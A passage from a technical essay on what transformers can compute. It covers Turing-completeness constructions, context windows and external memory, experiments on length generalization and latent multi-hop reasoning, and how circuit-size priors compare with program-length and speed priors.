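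For any given input length, a looped transformer is still a finite circuit made of copies of the same block. The loop only makes the circuit's depth depend on the input length. Networks that can run any program without changing at all are a stronger challenge to the circuit description.

### The program in the prompt and the interpreter in the weights

In *Ask, and it shall be given*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) constructed a transformer that works like a universal machine. Its weights are the same for every task, and for each computable function there is a finite prompt that makes it compute that function on inputs of any length.

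The prompt is a program in a small language for a machine with two tapes. Its instructions move a head one cell left or right, write a 0 or a 1, jump to another instruction if the current cell contains a given bit, or halt. The main loop of a parity program takes fewer than ten instructions. The network writes a record of each step it executes and reconstructs the current state of the tapes from that record. For a computation that takes a Turing machine t steps, the network generates on the order of t log t tokens, so a single general-purpose network is nearly as fast as one built for the task.

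Qiu and colleagues also rule out trivial explanations. The network and the prompt are both finite, so the network cannot have memorized the infinitely many computable functions, and the prompt cannot be a table of answers for infinitely many inputs.

The counting argument that limits GPT-2's weights to 2^(2 × 10⁹) functions does not apply to such a system, because part of the description of each computation comes from the prompt's writer, or from text the model generated earlier, rather than from the weights. This is the best reason to reject the claim that a language model is merely a circuit. The weights may contain an interpreter, and nobody can list what an interpreter will do without knowing its programs.

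The proof unrealistically assumes exact arithmetic, with precision that grows with the logarithm of n + t, and a window that holds the entire record of the computation. Later constructions remove one or both of these assumptions, but each adds another.

#### Fixed weights and fixed precision

Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, keep both the weights and the precision fixed. They treat the context window as a queue, a list in which items enter at the back and leave from the front. A Post machine, which has a finite rule table and an unlimited queue, can compute anything a Turing machine can. Its queue holds the Turing machine's tape as a ring. To return to a cell it has just passed, the machine moves symbols one at a time from the front to the back until that cell comes around again.

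This transformer needs only one layer with one attention head. Each token records a tape symbol and a machine state. At every step, attention fetches the symbol from the oldest token in the window, the network takes the state from the newest token, and the feed-forward part looks up the rule. The new token enters the window as the oldest drops out.

With this design, the window needs to be only as long as the tape, not the whole history. The history can be far longer, since a 100-digit binary counter fits on 100 cells but takes 2^100 increments to fill. Li and Wang prove that a window of length s, for s at least n, gives exactly the power of a Turing machine with memory proportional to s. The simulation is slower than the original machine, because going around the ring can take s tokens for each step. A thousand steps on a hundred cells may therefore need on the order of 100,000 tokens.

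Only the position code changes when the window gets longer. It marks the newest token with a 1, the token at the far end of the window with a 2, and everything between with a 0. Li and Wang give an explicit formula for the new code. Specifying a window length of a million tokens takes only 20 bits of outside information, but someone still has to choose the length before the run, whereas a Turing machine can use more tape as it runs.

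This explains how the theorem can be consistent with Qiao and colleagues' proof that a fixed transformer with fixed precision is not Turing-complete. Their model uses fixed position codes, which eventually repeat because they have finitely many digits.

#### Summarized reasoning

Brösamle and Eckstein also reduce the window from the length of the history to the length of the tape, but they use softmax attention and low precision. In summarized reasoning, the model writes a segment of text, ends it with a summary, and continues from the summary alone. In their construction, the summary contains the tape, the position of each head and the machine's state, which is enough to continue the computation.

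If the model summarized after every step, it would spend nearly all its tokens copying the tape, but if it summarized too rarely, the segments would become long. Brösamle and Eckstein therefore make the work in each segment proportional to the length of the summary. This keeps the total number of tokens proportional to the running time plus the input length, and no segment is longer than a constant times the memory used. Simulating a machine that runs for a million steps on a thousand cells would then take a few million tokens, give or take a constant factor, in segments of a few thousand.

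The network has to grow with the memory limit, but only slowly. Its depth and width are proportional to the logarithm of the limit, and its number of parameters to the cube of that logarithm. Going from a thousand cells to a trillion multiplies the logarithm by four and the parameters by about 64. This is therefore a family of networks rather than one universal network, though a network built for a trillion cells could handle almost any computation people would want to run on it.

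#### How special the weights have to be

Such networks exist in theory, but Qiao and colleagues give a reason to doubt that training could produce one that is always correct. They consider transformers with exact real-valued weights and assume that training draws the weights from a continuous probability distribution. If the network must do arithmetic by one fixed step-by-step procedure, the probability that it is correct at every input length is zero. Changing one digit has less effect as the input grows, so the weights that give the right answer both before and after the change lie in ever thinner slices of weight space.

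The result matters little in practice. Stored weights have finitely many bits, so they cannot follow a continuous distribution, and being correct at every length is much harder than being correct up to a million tokens. Experiments are needed to determine what training produces, and the next section covers them.

### What happens when the window is full

In *Position*, Cui, Wei and He (2026) object to most claims of Turing-completeness because a deployed model has a fixed context window and fixed precision. They argue that a proof that lets either one grow is about a family of models, just as a circuit family has a different circuit for each input length. They count the constructions by Qiu and colleagues and by Li and Wang among these proofs.

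This objection is more convincing for precision than for the window. A Turing machine remains the same machine when its tape grows during a computation. If the weights and the number format stay the same while the text gets longer, the text is a reasonable counterpart of the tape. Numbers with more bits, by contrast, require different hardware at every step of the calculation. But real models have a maximum window, and once the text no longer fits, something has to select which parts the model processes.

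Cui and colleagues call this component the context manager and show that the whole system's power depends on it. They limit it to simple operations, such as adding and removing tokens, because a manager that could run Python programs would make the system Turing-complete whatever the network did.

If the manager replaces old text with a summary that must fit in the same fixed window, the system has constant memory and can solve only the problems that a finite-state machine can. For example, it cannot check whether the text before a separator is identical to the text after it if the text can be any length. A window of a million 16-bit tokens holds 16 million bits. There are more strings of 17 million bits than possible windows, so at least two different strings must leave the model with the same window when it reaches the separator, and it processes both identically from then on.

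This doesn't conflict with Brösamle and Eckstein's theorem, because they let the segments and summaries grow with the memory the computation needs. With a fixed window, summaries let a model run for much longer, but they don't give it more memory. That can be very useful, since many long computations need little memory, but a task that needs three megabytes of working notes won't fit in a two-megabyte window.

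#### A queue outside the window

Another kind of manager keeps the whole text outside the model as a queue. The model reads the tokens at the front, and the manager adds the model's output to the back and then removes the first token. The 2024 paper *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* identifies this arrangement with a Lag system, a model of computation that Hao Wang introduced in 1963.

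Suppose the string is 1011 and the rule for a string that starts with 10 is to remove the first token and add a 1 to the end. The string becomes 0111, which is the same length. If every step removes one token and adds one, the memory can never exceed the length of the input, and the system has the power of a Turing machine with linear memory. If the model may add two tokens at a time, the string can grow, and the system is Turing-complete. According to Cui and colleagues, a window of two tokens is enough in both cases, but they leave open whether an ordinary transformer can produce two tokens in one step.

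A network with a window of two tokens computes a finite table with one entry for each pair of tokens, so a lookup table could replace it and the system would still be universal. The universality comes almost entirely from the loop and the growing memory. A language model with external memory is Turing-complete under these assumptions, but this gives no information about what the model has learned.

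*Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (2026) translates a small universal Turing machine into the rules of a Lag system. There are finitely many rules, so researchers can test a real language model on each one. If the model applies them all correctly and the loop around it works as specified, the combination can simulate any Turing machine.

#### Files and addresses

Files can store more than the window can hold, and they also help when position codes run out of bits. Inside the window, the network has to distinguish positions using numbers of limited precision. In a file system, it can write an address as text, and each additional digit multiplies the number of available addresses by ten. Twenty digits give 10²⁰ addresses, more than any existing storage system needs, and the window has to hold only the address and the contents of one location. With unlimited memory,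 the addresses themselves would eventually become too long for the window. A tape avoids this problem because its machine moves only one cell left or right at a time and doesn't need addresses.

### What the agent theorem proves

Qiao and colleagues prove that an agent built from fixed-precision transformers can perform computations that they show a single such transformer cannot. The agent has two transformers, four simple tools and a memory that can hold text of any length. The decision transformer reads the memory and determines whether to stop. If the agent continues, one tool prepares the input for the execution transformer, which carries out a step, and another tool writes the result back into memory. The other two tools check the stop signal and extract the final answer.

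For every Turing machine, they construct an agent of this kind that gives the same output on every input for which the machine halts. The precision of its transformers grows with the logarithm of the machine's number of states, but not with the length of the input or the running time. If the machine takes t steps, the agent calls the decision transformer at most t + 1 times. The tools run in linear time and are the same for every Turing machine. A single transformer can also perform both roles, with a prompt specifying which one.

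In this construction, the transformers contain the rule table, and each call performs one small, bounded computation. The theorem is therefore consistent with describing a single pass as a circuit, since the additional power comes from the loop, the memory and the tools. The linear-time limit on the tools is not very restrictive. A linear-time tool could carry out one step of a universal machine, so the limit alone does not ensure that the transformers, rather than the tools, carry out those steps.

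The theorem also assumes that every step is correct. If a real model gets each step right 99% of the time, and errors are independent and never repaired, it completes 30 steps without a mistake only about 74% of the time. A million-step computation would need an error rate below about one in a million.

Qiao and colleagues tested the trade-off on 1,300 arithmetic expressions with 1 to 30 operators, using three open-weight models. In one condition, the model received the whole expression and could reason in text before answering. In the other, the model chose the next operation and a tool extracted the two numbers. The model then calculated the result, and another tool put it back into the expression. The tools did no arithmetic and gave no feedback.

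On expressions with 30 operators, the agent was more accurate than the single model by 23 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, 18 for Qwen3 8B and 35 for GLM-4.5-Air. On short expressions, the agent sometimes did no better than the single model, or did worse, because each extra call is another chance to fail. For GLM-4.5-Air, overall accuracy rose from 73% to 83%. Mathematical errors fell from 341 to 126, but failures to follow the required format or finish within the output limit rose from 11 to 90.

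These results are consistent with the idea that external memory helps with long computations, but they don't test Turing-completeness. All the expressions would fit easily in the models' context windows, so the single model didn't fail for lack of memory. The agent may have done better mainly because the tools kept the expression intact and gave the model one small calculation at a time.

### Which description fits which system

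An agent with a disk has finite storage, as a laptop does, but a Turing machine is a good idealization of the agent as long as the agent's procedure doesn't depend on how much storage it has. The table uses the same standard for the other systems.

| System | Description that fits | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Single pass | One finite Boolean circuit; a TC0 family if the input length may grow | Fixed number of layers; for the family, at most logarithmic precision |
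| Model that generates text within a finite window | A finite-state machine whose memory is the window; a larger circuit if the number of tokens has a limit | Fixed weights and precision; nothing stored outside the window, and any summary must fit inside it |
| Model with growing external memory | A Turing machine whose rule table is in the weights and tools; a universal machine if those rules can interpret any program placed in memory | Memory and running time without a fixed limit; reliable reading and writing at any distance; every step correct |

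## What experiments on trained networks show

The theorems in the previous sections address whether weights that solve a problem exist, not whether training finds them. An upper bound such as TC0 applies to every setting of the weights, so no training method can get around it. A construction shows only that some setting solves a problem, and gradient descent, the standard training method, may never reach that setting. A trained network may therefore fail because of its architecture or its training.

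A network can also do well on new inputs of the lengths it trained on and still fail on longer ones. Success on longer inputs, called length generalization, is better evidence that it has learned a general rule. In 2022 Delétang and colleagues trained more than 20,000 networks on 15 tasks, using inputs of up to 40 symbols, and tested them on inputs of up to 500. They grouped the tasks by the Chomsky hierarchy, which ranks problems by the memory they need, from a fixed number of states to a stack to a tape. Parity is among the easiest tasks in this ranking. Recurrent networks solved it at every tested length, but transformers did barely better than guessing.

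In a 2024 paper on chain of thought, Li and colleagues tested transformers on tasks that seem to need many sequential steps: composing permutations, repeatedly squaring a number and evaluating circuits. Writing out intermediate results greatly improved accuracy. Shallow transformers benefited most, as one would expect if depth was limiting accuracy.

### How far each layer reaches

Later experiments measured how extra layers affect the length of list a transformer can handle. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) trained transformers to read a list of even permutations of five objects and give the combined permutation at every position. Each network trained on 100 million lists of up to 1,024 permutations. One series of networks had 6 to 24 layers and vectors of 512 numbers, and the other had six layers and vectors of 128 to 1,024 numbers. For each size, Merrill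 and Sabharwal took the best of several training runs and recorded the last position at which accuracy was at least 95%.

The number of layers d and the length n that a network could handle roughly followed d = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8, so adding about five layers doubled the length. Widening the network helped much less, since doubling the size of its vectors added only about seven permutations to the length it could handle. At that rate, a six-layer network would need vectors of about 500 trillion numbers to match a network with 24 layers.

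The circuit bounds predict this pattern. If TC0 differs from NC1, no fixed depth is enough for lists of every length unless the width grows faster than any polynomial. However, four widths are too few to establish an exponential law. Training also found no better six-layer solutions, but the experiment can't rule them out.

Merrill and Sabharwal also designed a network by hand for this kind of task. It needs four more layers for each doubling of the length. The trained networks' figure of 4.8 is similar, and they take this as a sign that training found a comparable method. But the intercepts are very different. The table compares the trained networks with this design and with the tree from the section on single passes, which needs only one layer per doubling.

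| Layers | Merrill and Sabharwal's design | Trained networks (fitted line) | Tree with one layer per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 permutation | 23 | 64 |
| 12 | 2 | 55 | 4,096 |
| 24 | 16 | 310 | 17 million |

Training therefore found something much better than Merrill and Sabharwal's design at these sizes, and much worse than the tree.

Large language models are deeper than any of these networks. At 80 layers, the depth of Llama 3.1 70B, Merrill and Sabharwal's design handles about 262,000 permutations, and extending the fitted line gives about a million. At either length, the asymptotic limit would hardly matter within today's context windows. But this conclusion extrapolates from 24 layers to 80, and from networks trained only on permutations to models trained on text. Training on text does little to make a model devote its layers to permutations.

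### Parity with and without pause tokens

Parity needs much less depth: the hand-built solution with one pause token per bit takes only two layers. Training has trouble finding it.

London and Kanade trained two-layer transformers with four attention heads per layer to compute the parity of strings of 20 to 300 bits. When the correct answer was the only training signal, no version did better than guessing at any length, with or without pause tokens. Parity is hard to learn by gradient descent because partial progress doesn't reduce the error. A network that computes the parity of all the bits but one is still right only half the time.

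London and Kanade then added hints, which are target outputs for the intermediate positions. The target for pause token j was whether the string contained at least j ones, the same intermediate result as in the hand-built solution. With these hints, the networks with pause tokens learned parity better than any others. A standard network without pause tokens, where each position has access only to earlier ones, did no better than guessing once strings reached 100 bits. When London and Kanade gave every position access to the whole string, the network without pause tokens stayed nearly perfect until strings reached 200 bits.

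Much of the benefit of pause tokens thus seems to come from their position after the input, where they can attend to all of it. The comparison also isn't quite fair, because the standard network got different hints. Its earlier positions can't count the ones in the whole string, so its hints were the parity of the bits up to each position. Computing these parities in one pass is as hard as the original task.

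London and Kanade have no proof that two layers need pause tokens for parity when the precision is logarithmic, so the failure at 100 bits may be a failure of training. They also did not test the AC0 bound, which applies only when numbers are too coarse to count the input. Testing it would have required either extremely long strings or heavily compressed networks, which they found unstable to train.

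### Chains of thought beyond the training length

A chain of thought removes the depth limit, but a network that learns from short chains may not continue correctly on long ones. Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* using C-RASP, a small programming language whose main operation is to count the earlier positions that have some property. An existing theory of learning predicts that transformers will generalize to longer inputs on tasks that C-RASP programs can solve. Kraus and colleagues prove that such programs solve only problems in TC0, even when they write a chain of thought, so the extra power of chain of thought would not carry over to greater lengths with an ordinary vocabulary and standard position codes.

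The theory describes an idealized learner, not gradient descent, and the theorem doesn't predict the length at which a given network will fail. But it identifies two operations that cause problems: finding an item by its position, and finding the latest of several entries about the same item.

Kraus and colleagues propose a change of format for each. The first adds "signposts", unique labels next to the input items, so the chain can refer to an item by repeating its label. The second records both the old and the new value whenever something changes. Suppose a tape cell started at 0, and the chain contains three "0 to 1" entries and two "1 to 0" entries for it. The cell must now hold 1, and the network can work this out by counting the entries, without finding the latest one.

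They tested these formats on six-layer transformers with 25 million parameters, training on lengths of up to 30 or 50 and testing on up to twice that:

- **Parity:** a standard chain failed on longer strings, but one based on counting worked up to twice the training length. For 1011 it consists of "even, odd, even, odd". The network alternates until it has written one more word than there are ones in the input, and the last word is the answer.
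- **Permutations of five objects:** signposts extended success to 1.7 times the training length, and recording changes improved the results further.
- **Boolean formulas:** signposts clearly improved accuracy on longer formulas.

These results come from the best three training runs for each format, so a typical run probably did worse. The parity result also shows that a complexity class can't explain every failure, because parity is in TC0 and whether the network generalized depended on how the chain was written.

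Signposts require a vocabulary that grows with the input. For a window of N tokens, N/2 labels are enough, so a real model could have all the labels it needs, but a larger window would require more. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) describes the experimental evidence on longer inputs as mixed. It proves a more favorable result for gradient descent on a permutation task, but Kraus and colleagues point out that this proof also relies on a growing supply of labels.

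### Shortcuts in a long trace

Sometimes a network fails on longer problems because it learned a different rule from the intended one. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of training the same six-layer transformer to evaluate nested expressions, keeping only the last digit of each result. In add(square(double(2)), 1), doubling 2 gives 4, squaring 4 gives 16, which is kept as 6, and adding 1 gives 7. The chain-of-thought model reads the whole calculation as one long text, while the recursive model starts a fresh text for each subproblem and passes only the answer back.

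The training examples had traces of up to 595 tokens, counting every step of the calculation. Accuracy on new expressions was as follows:

| Trace length relative to the training limit | Chain of thought | Recursive model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 | 79.0% | 99.3% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 | 24.5% | 99.3% |
| 1.5 to 2 | 14.2% | 99.6% |
| 3 to 5 | 10.1% | 92.4% |
| More than 5 | 9.7% | 76.4% |

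At twice the training length, the chain-of-thought model did about as well as guessing among the ten possible digits. Yang and colleagues prove that a transformer reading the whole trace can imitate the recursive model with a constant number of extra layers. The proof assumes hard attention and a somewhat larger network, but it suggests that a basic limit of the architecture is unlikely to explain the poor result.

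The test is easier for the recursive model in one respect, because a long calculation can consist of many short subproblems. Most of the texts it processes are therefore no longer than those in training. Its accuracy fell in the last row of the table, where some subproblems were longer than the training texts.

A second experiment tested directly for shortcuts. In one version, a value from deep inside the calculation always equaled the final answer during training, but not at test time. The chain-of-thought model gave that value in 92.7% of cases and the right answer in 7.0%. The recursive model, which had no access to that value, was right 87.3% of the time. Across six such tests, the chain-of-thought model's accuracy ranged from 0.3% to 14.7%, although it had been nearly perfect on test examples from the training distribution.

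Yang and colleagues attribute the network's shortcut to a preference for simple rules, because copying a value takes a shorter description than evaluating an expression. Their experiments show that the network took the shortcut, but don't measure the description length of what it learned.

### Frontier models without written reasoning

Large language models offer another test of how much a network can work out in a single pass, before it writes anything. Many attempts to measure this are unreliable because the models write out their reasoning anyway. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) found that 29 open-weight models answered at length a third of the time when told to show no working. In 16 of 20 published comparisons, nothing had prevented this. The most accurate of the 36 models tested seemed to gain only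 2.7 percentage points from chain of thought when the researchers just asked for a direct answer as the baseline, but 16.0 points when they forced one.

*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) approximates a single pass on several benchmarks by limiting output to 32 tokens, but generating 32 tokens takes 32 passes. It also classifies two multiple-choice benchmarks as TC0 tasks, though any finite set of questions belongs to all of these circuit classes.

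The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt used a stricter method in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (2025). He made Anthropic's models answer immediately by writing the word "Answer:" for them. On 907 mostly easy competition problems, Claude Opus 4.5 got 45% right, compared with 91% when it could write up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning. An answer several tokens long still takes several passes through the network, but it leaves little room for written reasoning.

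Greenblatt then added filler between the problem and the answer. Counting from 1 to 300 raised Opus 4.5's score from 45% to 51%, as did 300 words of meaningless Latin. Stating the problem five times worked equally well. On arithmetic expressions with five to seven operations, ten copies of the problem raised the score from 47% to 60%. GPT-4, an older model, showed no measurable gain on the same expressions. More filler didn't always help. It lowered Gemini 3 Pro's arithmetic score from 53% to 32%, although repeating the problem raised the score to 68%.

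Filler plays the same role as pause tokens, and here it helped without the special hints that London and Kanade's small networks needed. Repeating the problem may also help because the later copies can draw on the whole problem, including its end. The scores fit the theory that extra width adds less than extra steps, since filler added 6 points and written reasoning added about 45. But companies train these models extensively to reason in writing, so the difference reflects training as well as depth.

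#### Questions with several hops

To answer a question such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?", a model must first recall that Tesla died at 86 and then that element 86 is radon. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) tested this with invented facts, so that models couldn't have memorized the combined answer. After further training on these facts, models including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B could not combine two of them without writing out the intermediate step, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with one they already knew. A model can therefore do two lookups in sequence in one pass, but learning each fact separately doesn't ensure that it can use them together.

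Newer models do better on multi-hop questions about facts they already know. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (2026), Greenblatt reports that Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions with filler, compared with 46% and 18% without it. GPT-4's best scores were 9.7% and 3.9%. On four-hop questions, every model was at or near chance. The Gemini results are less certain than the others because the model's reasoning can't be switched off. Greenblatt counted any answer with visible reasoning as wrong, but some hidden reasoning may have remained.

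The four-hop failure is not a direct consequence of the TC0 bound, because four lookups are few compared with the number of layers in a large model. Another of Greenblatt's tests supports this. He put a table of all possible facts for each hop into the prompt, so the model only had to match entries. With repeated prompts, Opus 4.5 then answered two- and three-hop questions perfectly and more than 75% of four-hop questions. The harder part seems to be recalling stored facts in the right order, possibly because a fact stored in an early layer is no longer available by the time a later layer has worked out which fact is needed.

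Models also did better when they could recall the facts in parallel. When asked to add uranium's atomic number and Euler's age at death, Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 168 in all 128 trials. Adding several facts was generally easier than following the same number of hops, though the difference was smaller than Greenblatt had expected.

#### Training in written reasoning

In one experiment, training a model to reason in writing barely changed its accuracy in a single pass. *What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026) compared two versions of Kev, an open model that makes each decision in one forward pass. One was built from a base model and the other from a version of that model that had learned to think before answering. On 738 items from real tasks, the two scored 87.2% and 87.4% with four billion parameters, and both scored 90.1% with nine billion.

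Most of the errors were on items that need reasoning. In one pass, models with four and nine billion parameters answered 53–60% of these items correctly, and models with 27 billion answered 62–70%. Skills learned for written reasoning did not help when the models could not write out their reasoning.

Newer frontier models are harder to test this way. Ariel and colleagues report that flagship models no longer let users switch reasoning off, so the measured benefit of written reasoning depends on how researchers construct the direct answer.

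## What a length-based prior over circuits favors

The universal prior favors functions with short programs. If a trained network is a circuit, the natural alternative is a prior that favors functions whose circuits have short descriptions. The two rankings can differ completely, even for simple rules. The next section discusses whether training follows either one.

### A code for circuits

One can write down a circuit by numbering its input bits and gates, then listing each gate's type and the numbers of the two wires it reads. If the circuit has s gates and far fewer inputs, each wire number takes about log₂ s bits, so the list takes about 2s log₂ s bits. The twelve-gate parity circuit from the first section has 16 wires, counting its four inputs. Each gate needs two bits for its type and four for each wire it reads, so the list is 120 bits long. A circuit of a million gates takes about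 40 million bits. *PAC-learning gains of Turing machines over circuits and neural networks* (Pinon, Jungers and Delvenne, 2022) uses a code of this kind.

A circuit prior gives each circuit a weight of 2^(−L), where L is the length of its gate list. A function's weight is the sum of the weights of all the circuits that compute it. Renumbering the gates produces many circuits for the same function, which can cut the function's effective length by up to about half, but a factor of two doesn't affect the comparisons below.

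The circuit prior differs most from the universal prior in how it treats loops. A program that repeats a block of instructions contains the block only once. Raising the number of repetitions from a thousand to a million adds about ten bits to the program but multiplies the number of gates in the equivalent circuit by a thousand.

### Unrolling a program

Unrolling turns a program into a circuit by giving each step its own gates. The construction in the first section needs about T² gates for T steps because each layer recomputes every tape cell, although the machine changes only the cell under its head. The circuit can't skip the other cells because the head's position may depend on the input.

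In 1979 Nicholas Pippenger and Michael Fischer reduced the number of gates to about T log T. They rearranged the computation so that the head follows the same route for every input, so at each step the circuit needs gates only for the cell where the head is known to be. The new machine keeps nearby symbols in small blocks and distant ones in blocks of doubling size, and moves symbols between blocks on a fixed timetable. Larger blocks take longer to move but are moved less often, so each block size adds a number of steps proportional to T, and there are about log T sizes. For a million steps, T log₂ T is about 20 million, while T² is a trillion.

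In the version that Pinon and colleagues use, the number of gates is at most a constant times T log T times the number of rules in the machine. A short program that finishes quickly therefore always unrolls into a fairly small circuit, but one that runs for a long time may have no small circuit.

### Circuit size and running time

The complexity theorist Eric Allender introduced KT complexity as a variant of Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given string. The KT complexity of a string is the smallest possible sum of two numbers: the length of a program that can produce any requested bit of the string, and the number of steps it needs to do so. To apply this to a function, one lists its answers for all possible inputs as one string, so that requesting a bit is the same as evaluating the function on one input.

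The KT complexity of this list and the size of the function's smallest circuit are polynomially related, meaning that each is at most a fixed power of the other, provided the circuit has at least as many gates as inputs. A program can store the circuit's gates and evaluate them one at a time, so a small circuit gives a low KT complexity. Conversely, unrolling a short, fast program gives a small circuit.

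A circuit prior therefore loosely resembles a speed prior. The resemblance is only loose because description length appears in the exponent of the weight. If one code describes a function in 1,000 bits and another uses a million, the lengths are polynomially related, but the weights are 2^−1,000 and 2^−1,000,000.

Speed priors also differ in how heavily they penalize time. In Jürgen Schmidhuber's original version, doubling a program's running time halves its weight, so running for a million steps adds a penalty of about 20 bits. Under KT complexity, the penalty is a million bits, and a circuit prior's penalty is closer to KT's. An argument that a preference for speed would discourage deception, for example, depends on which penalty the prior uses.

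### An example in which the ranking flips

Suppose two rules each take a 100-bit input and give a one-bit answer. Rule A applies the same step a million times and then outputs one bit of the result. Each step takes a circuit of 1,000 gates. Rule B stores the answers to 10,000 inputs in a table and answers 0 to every other input.

Rule A's program contains the gate list for one step, which takes about 20,000 bits, and a short instruction to repeat that step. Rule B's program has to contain 10,000 inputs of 100 bits each, or about a million bits. The universal prior therefore favors Rule A by a factor of about 2^980,000.

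Rule A has a billion gates when unrolled, and listing them takes about 60 billion bits. Rule B needs 99 AND gates for each entry whose answer is 1, to check that all 100 bits match, and an OR gate for each such entry after the first, to combine the results. It also needs 100 NOT gates, which all the entries share. If every answer is 1, Rule B has about a million gates, and listing them takes 40 million bits. If Rule A has no smaller circuit, the circuit prior favors Rule B by a factor of about 2^(6 × 10¹⁰).

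| Measure | Rule A | Rule B | Favored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program length | 2 × 10⁴ | 10⁶ | A |
| Program length plus the logarithm of the number of steps | 2 × 10⁴ | 10⁶ | A |
| Program length plus the number of steps (KT) | 10⁹ | 10⁶ | B |
| Length of the gate list | 6 × 10¹⁰ | 4 × 10⁷ | B |

The second row follows Schmidhuber's penalty. It barely differs from the first, because the logarithm of a billion steps is only 30.

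Both priors would favor Rule A if it repeated its step fewer than about a thousand times. A plain table is longer than Rule A's program once it has more than about 200 entries, but it takes more gates than the unrolled circuit only above about ten million entries. More efficient ways of memorizing raise both thresholds. A learner that always chose the smallest circuit consistent with its data could therefore keep memorizing long after one that chose the shortest program had switched to the rule.

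### What a circuit prior favors and penalizes

The length of the gate list depends on the total number of gates, so a circuit prior favors rules that need few gates. It does not directly favor arranging those gates in parallel. The parity of 1,000 bits takes 3,996 gates whether the exclusive-ors form a tree or a chain, although the tree is 30 gates deep and the chain is 2,997. A shallow rule is favored if it is also reasonably narrow, but a wide one can need many gates. Applying a 1,000-gate test to a million positions at once takes a billion gates, as many as Rule A.

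Reusing intermediate results saves gates, because the output of one gate can feed any number of others. For example, Rule B's circuit can divide the 100 input bits into ten blocks of ten and compute, for each block, which of the 1,024 possible patterns is present. That takes about 11,000 gates. Each table entry then needs only nine AND gates instead of 99 to combine the right pattern from each block. The table shrinks from a million gates to about 111,000, and its gate list from 40 million bits to fewer than four million.

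Tables of moderate size generally need few gates. When exceptions share patterns, memorizing each one takes about ten gates. A simple rule with a few hundred exceptions can easily have a smaller circuit than a uniform rule that needs a long calculation.

Approximations can also make a circuit's description much shorter. A circuit can determine which of two 100-bit numbers is larger with about five gates per bit, or 500 gates, which take about 9,000 bits to list. Comparing only the first 20 bits takes 100 gates and about 1,300 bits, and gives the wrong answer for at most about one random pair in a million. The circuit prior therefore favors the approximation by a factor of about 2^7,700 until an example contradicts it. The universal prior has no such preference, because a loop over the bits is about equally long in both cases, and the instruction to stop after 20 may even make the approximate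 program longer.

Exhaustive search, by contrast, has a short program but an enormous circuit. Suppose a rule tries every 40-bit key, checking each with a 1,000-gate test. The program takes about 20,000 bits, but an unrolled circuit needs a copy of the test for each of the 2^40 keys, or about 10¹⁵ gates. Long simulations also need very large circuits, because unrolling them repeats the gates for every step.

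A circuit prior also penalizes interpreters that run short programs. Under the universal prior, an interpreter for a convenient language adds a fixed number of bits, and every program in that language may then be shorter. In a circuit, each interpreted step needs its own gates to read an instruction and select the operation. If the program never changes, wiring in its operations directly takes fewer gates. An interpreter is worth including only if the input determines which program to run, as a prompt can.

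### Compressed descriptions, shared weights and limited depth

These conclusions depend on listing every gate separately. Suppose the code also allows the instruction "repeat this block a million times". Rule A's billion-gate circuit then has a description of about 20,000 bits, so the prior favors Rule A again.

If any program that prints a circuit counts as a description of it, the circuit prior is nearly the same as the universal prior for functions of a fixed number of bits. For any program that halts on every 100-bit input, a second program can run it on all those inputs and print a circuit that contains the answers as a table. The second program is only slightly longer than the first, however long the first takes to run. To keep long computations from having short descriptions, the prior would need a separate limit on the size or depth of the printed circuit.

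A limit on size alone might not exclude Rule A, because its billion gates are far fewer than the 4 × 10¹⁴ in GPT-2's circuit. A limit on depth is more restrictive. If each repetition adds even one gate to the longest path, the unrolled circuit is at least a million gates deep, so a lower limit would give Rule A no weight unless it had a shallower circuit. A depth limit also favors parallel work, unlike the plain gate list. For example, a depth limit of 100 gates allows the parity tree for 1,000 bits but excludes the chain.

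Transformers use a code between these extremes, because each layer applies the same weights at every position. If a 1,000-gate test runs at all 1,024 positions of GPT-2's window, a gate-by-gate list takes about 41 million bits, while a code that lists the shared block once takes about 20,000. This sharing shortens the description of steps repeated in parallel. It doesn't shorten the description of Rule A, whose repetitions come one after another, because each layer has its own weights. Looped transformers and models that generate text do reuse their weights in sequence, so the description of a repeated step no longer grows with the number of repetitions, although the system still has to carry them out.

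### Why unrolling gives only an upper bound

Unrolling shows that a circuit of a certain size exists, but a much smaller one may compute the same function. Suppose Rule A's step multiplies a number by 3 and keeps the remainder after division by 1,000,003. This step takes somewhat fewer than 1,000 gates, so unrolling a million repetitions gives a circuit with hundreds of millions of gates. But a million of these steps have the same effect as one step that multiplies by 222,223 instead of 3. That step takes fewer than 20,000 gates. Both priors then favor Rule A over Rule B, even when Rule B's table shares its patterns.

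Other steps may have no such shortcut, but confirming that requires a proof that every small circuit fails. Shannon's counting argument shows that almost all functions need enormous circuits, but it doesn't identify any of them. Until recently, complexity theorists could prove very little about how large a circuit an explicit function needs, where "explicit" means that somebody can specify the function and a reasonable algorithm can compute it.

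The usual method is gate elimination. A mathematician sets one input bit to a constant and shows that several gates become unnecessary. If this removes three gates for each of nearly all n input bits, the original circuit had nearly 3n gates. Progress with this method has been slow. *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026) cites a bound of about 3.1n by Li and Yang from 2022 and an improvement to about 3.5n in a 2026 preprint by Mishra and Santhanam. Both bounds hold for circuits that may use any two-input gate. For the logic problem 3-SAT, *A (17/7−o(1))n Circuit Lower Bound for Binary-Encoded 3-SAT* (2026) reaches only about 2.4n.

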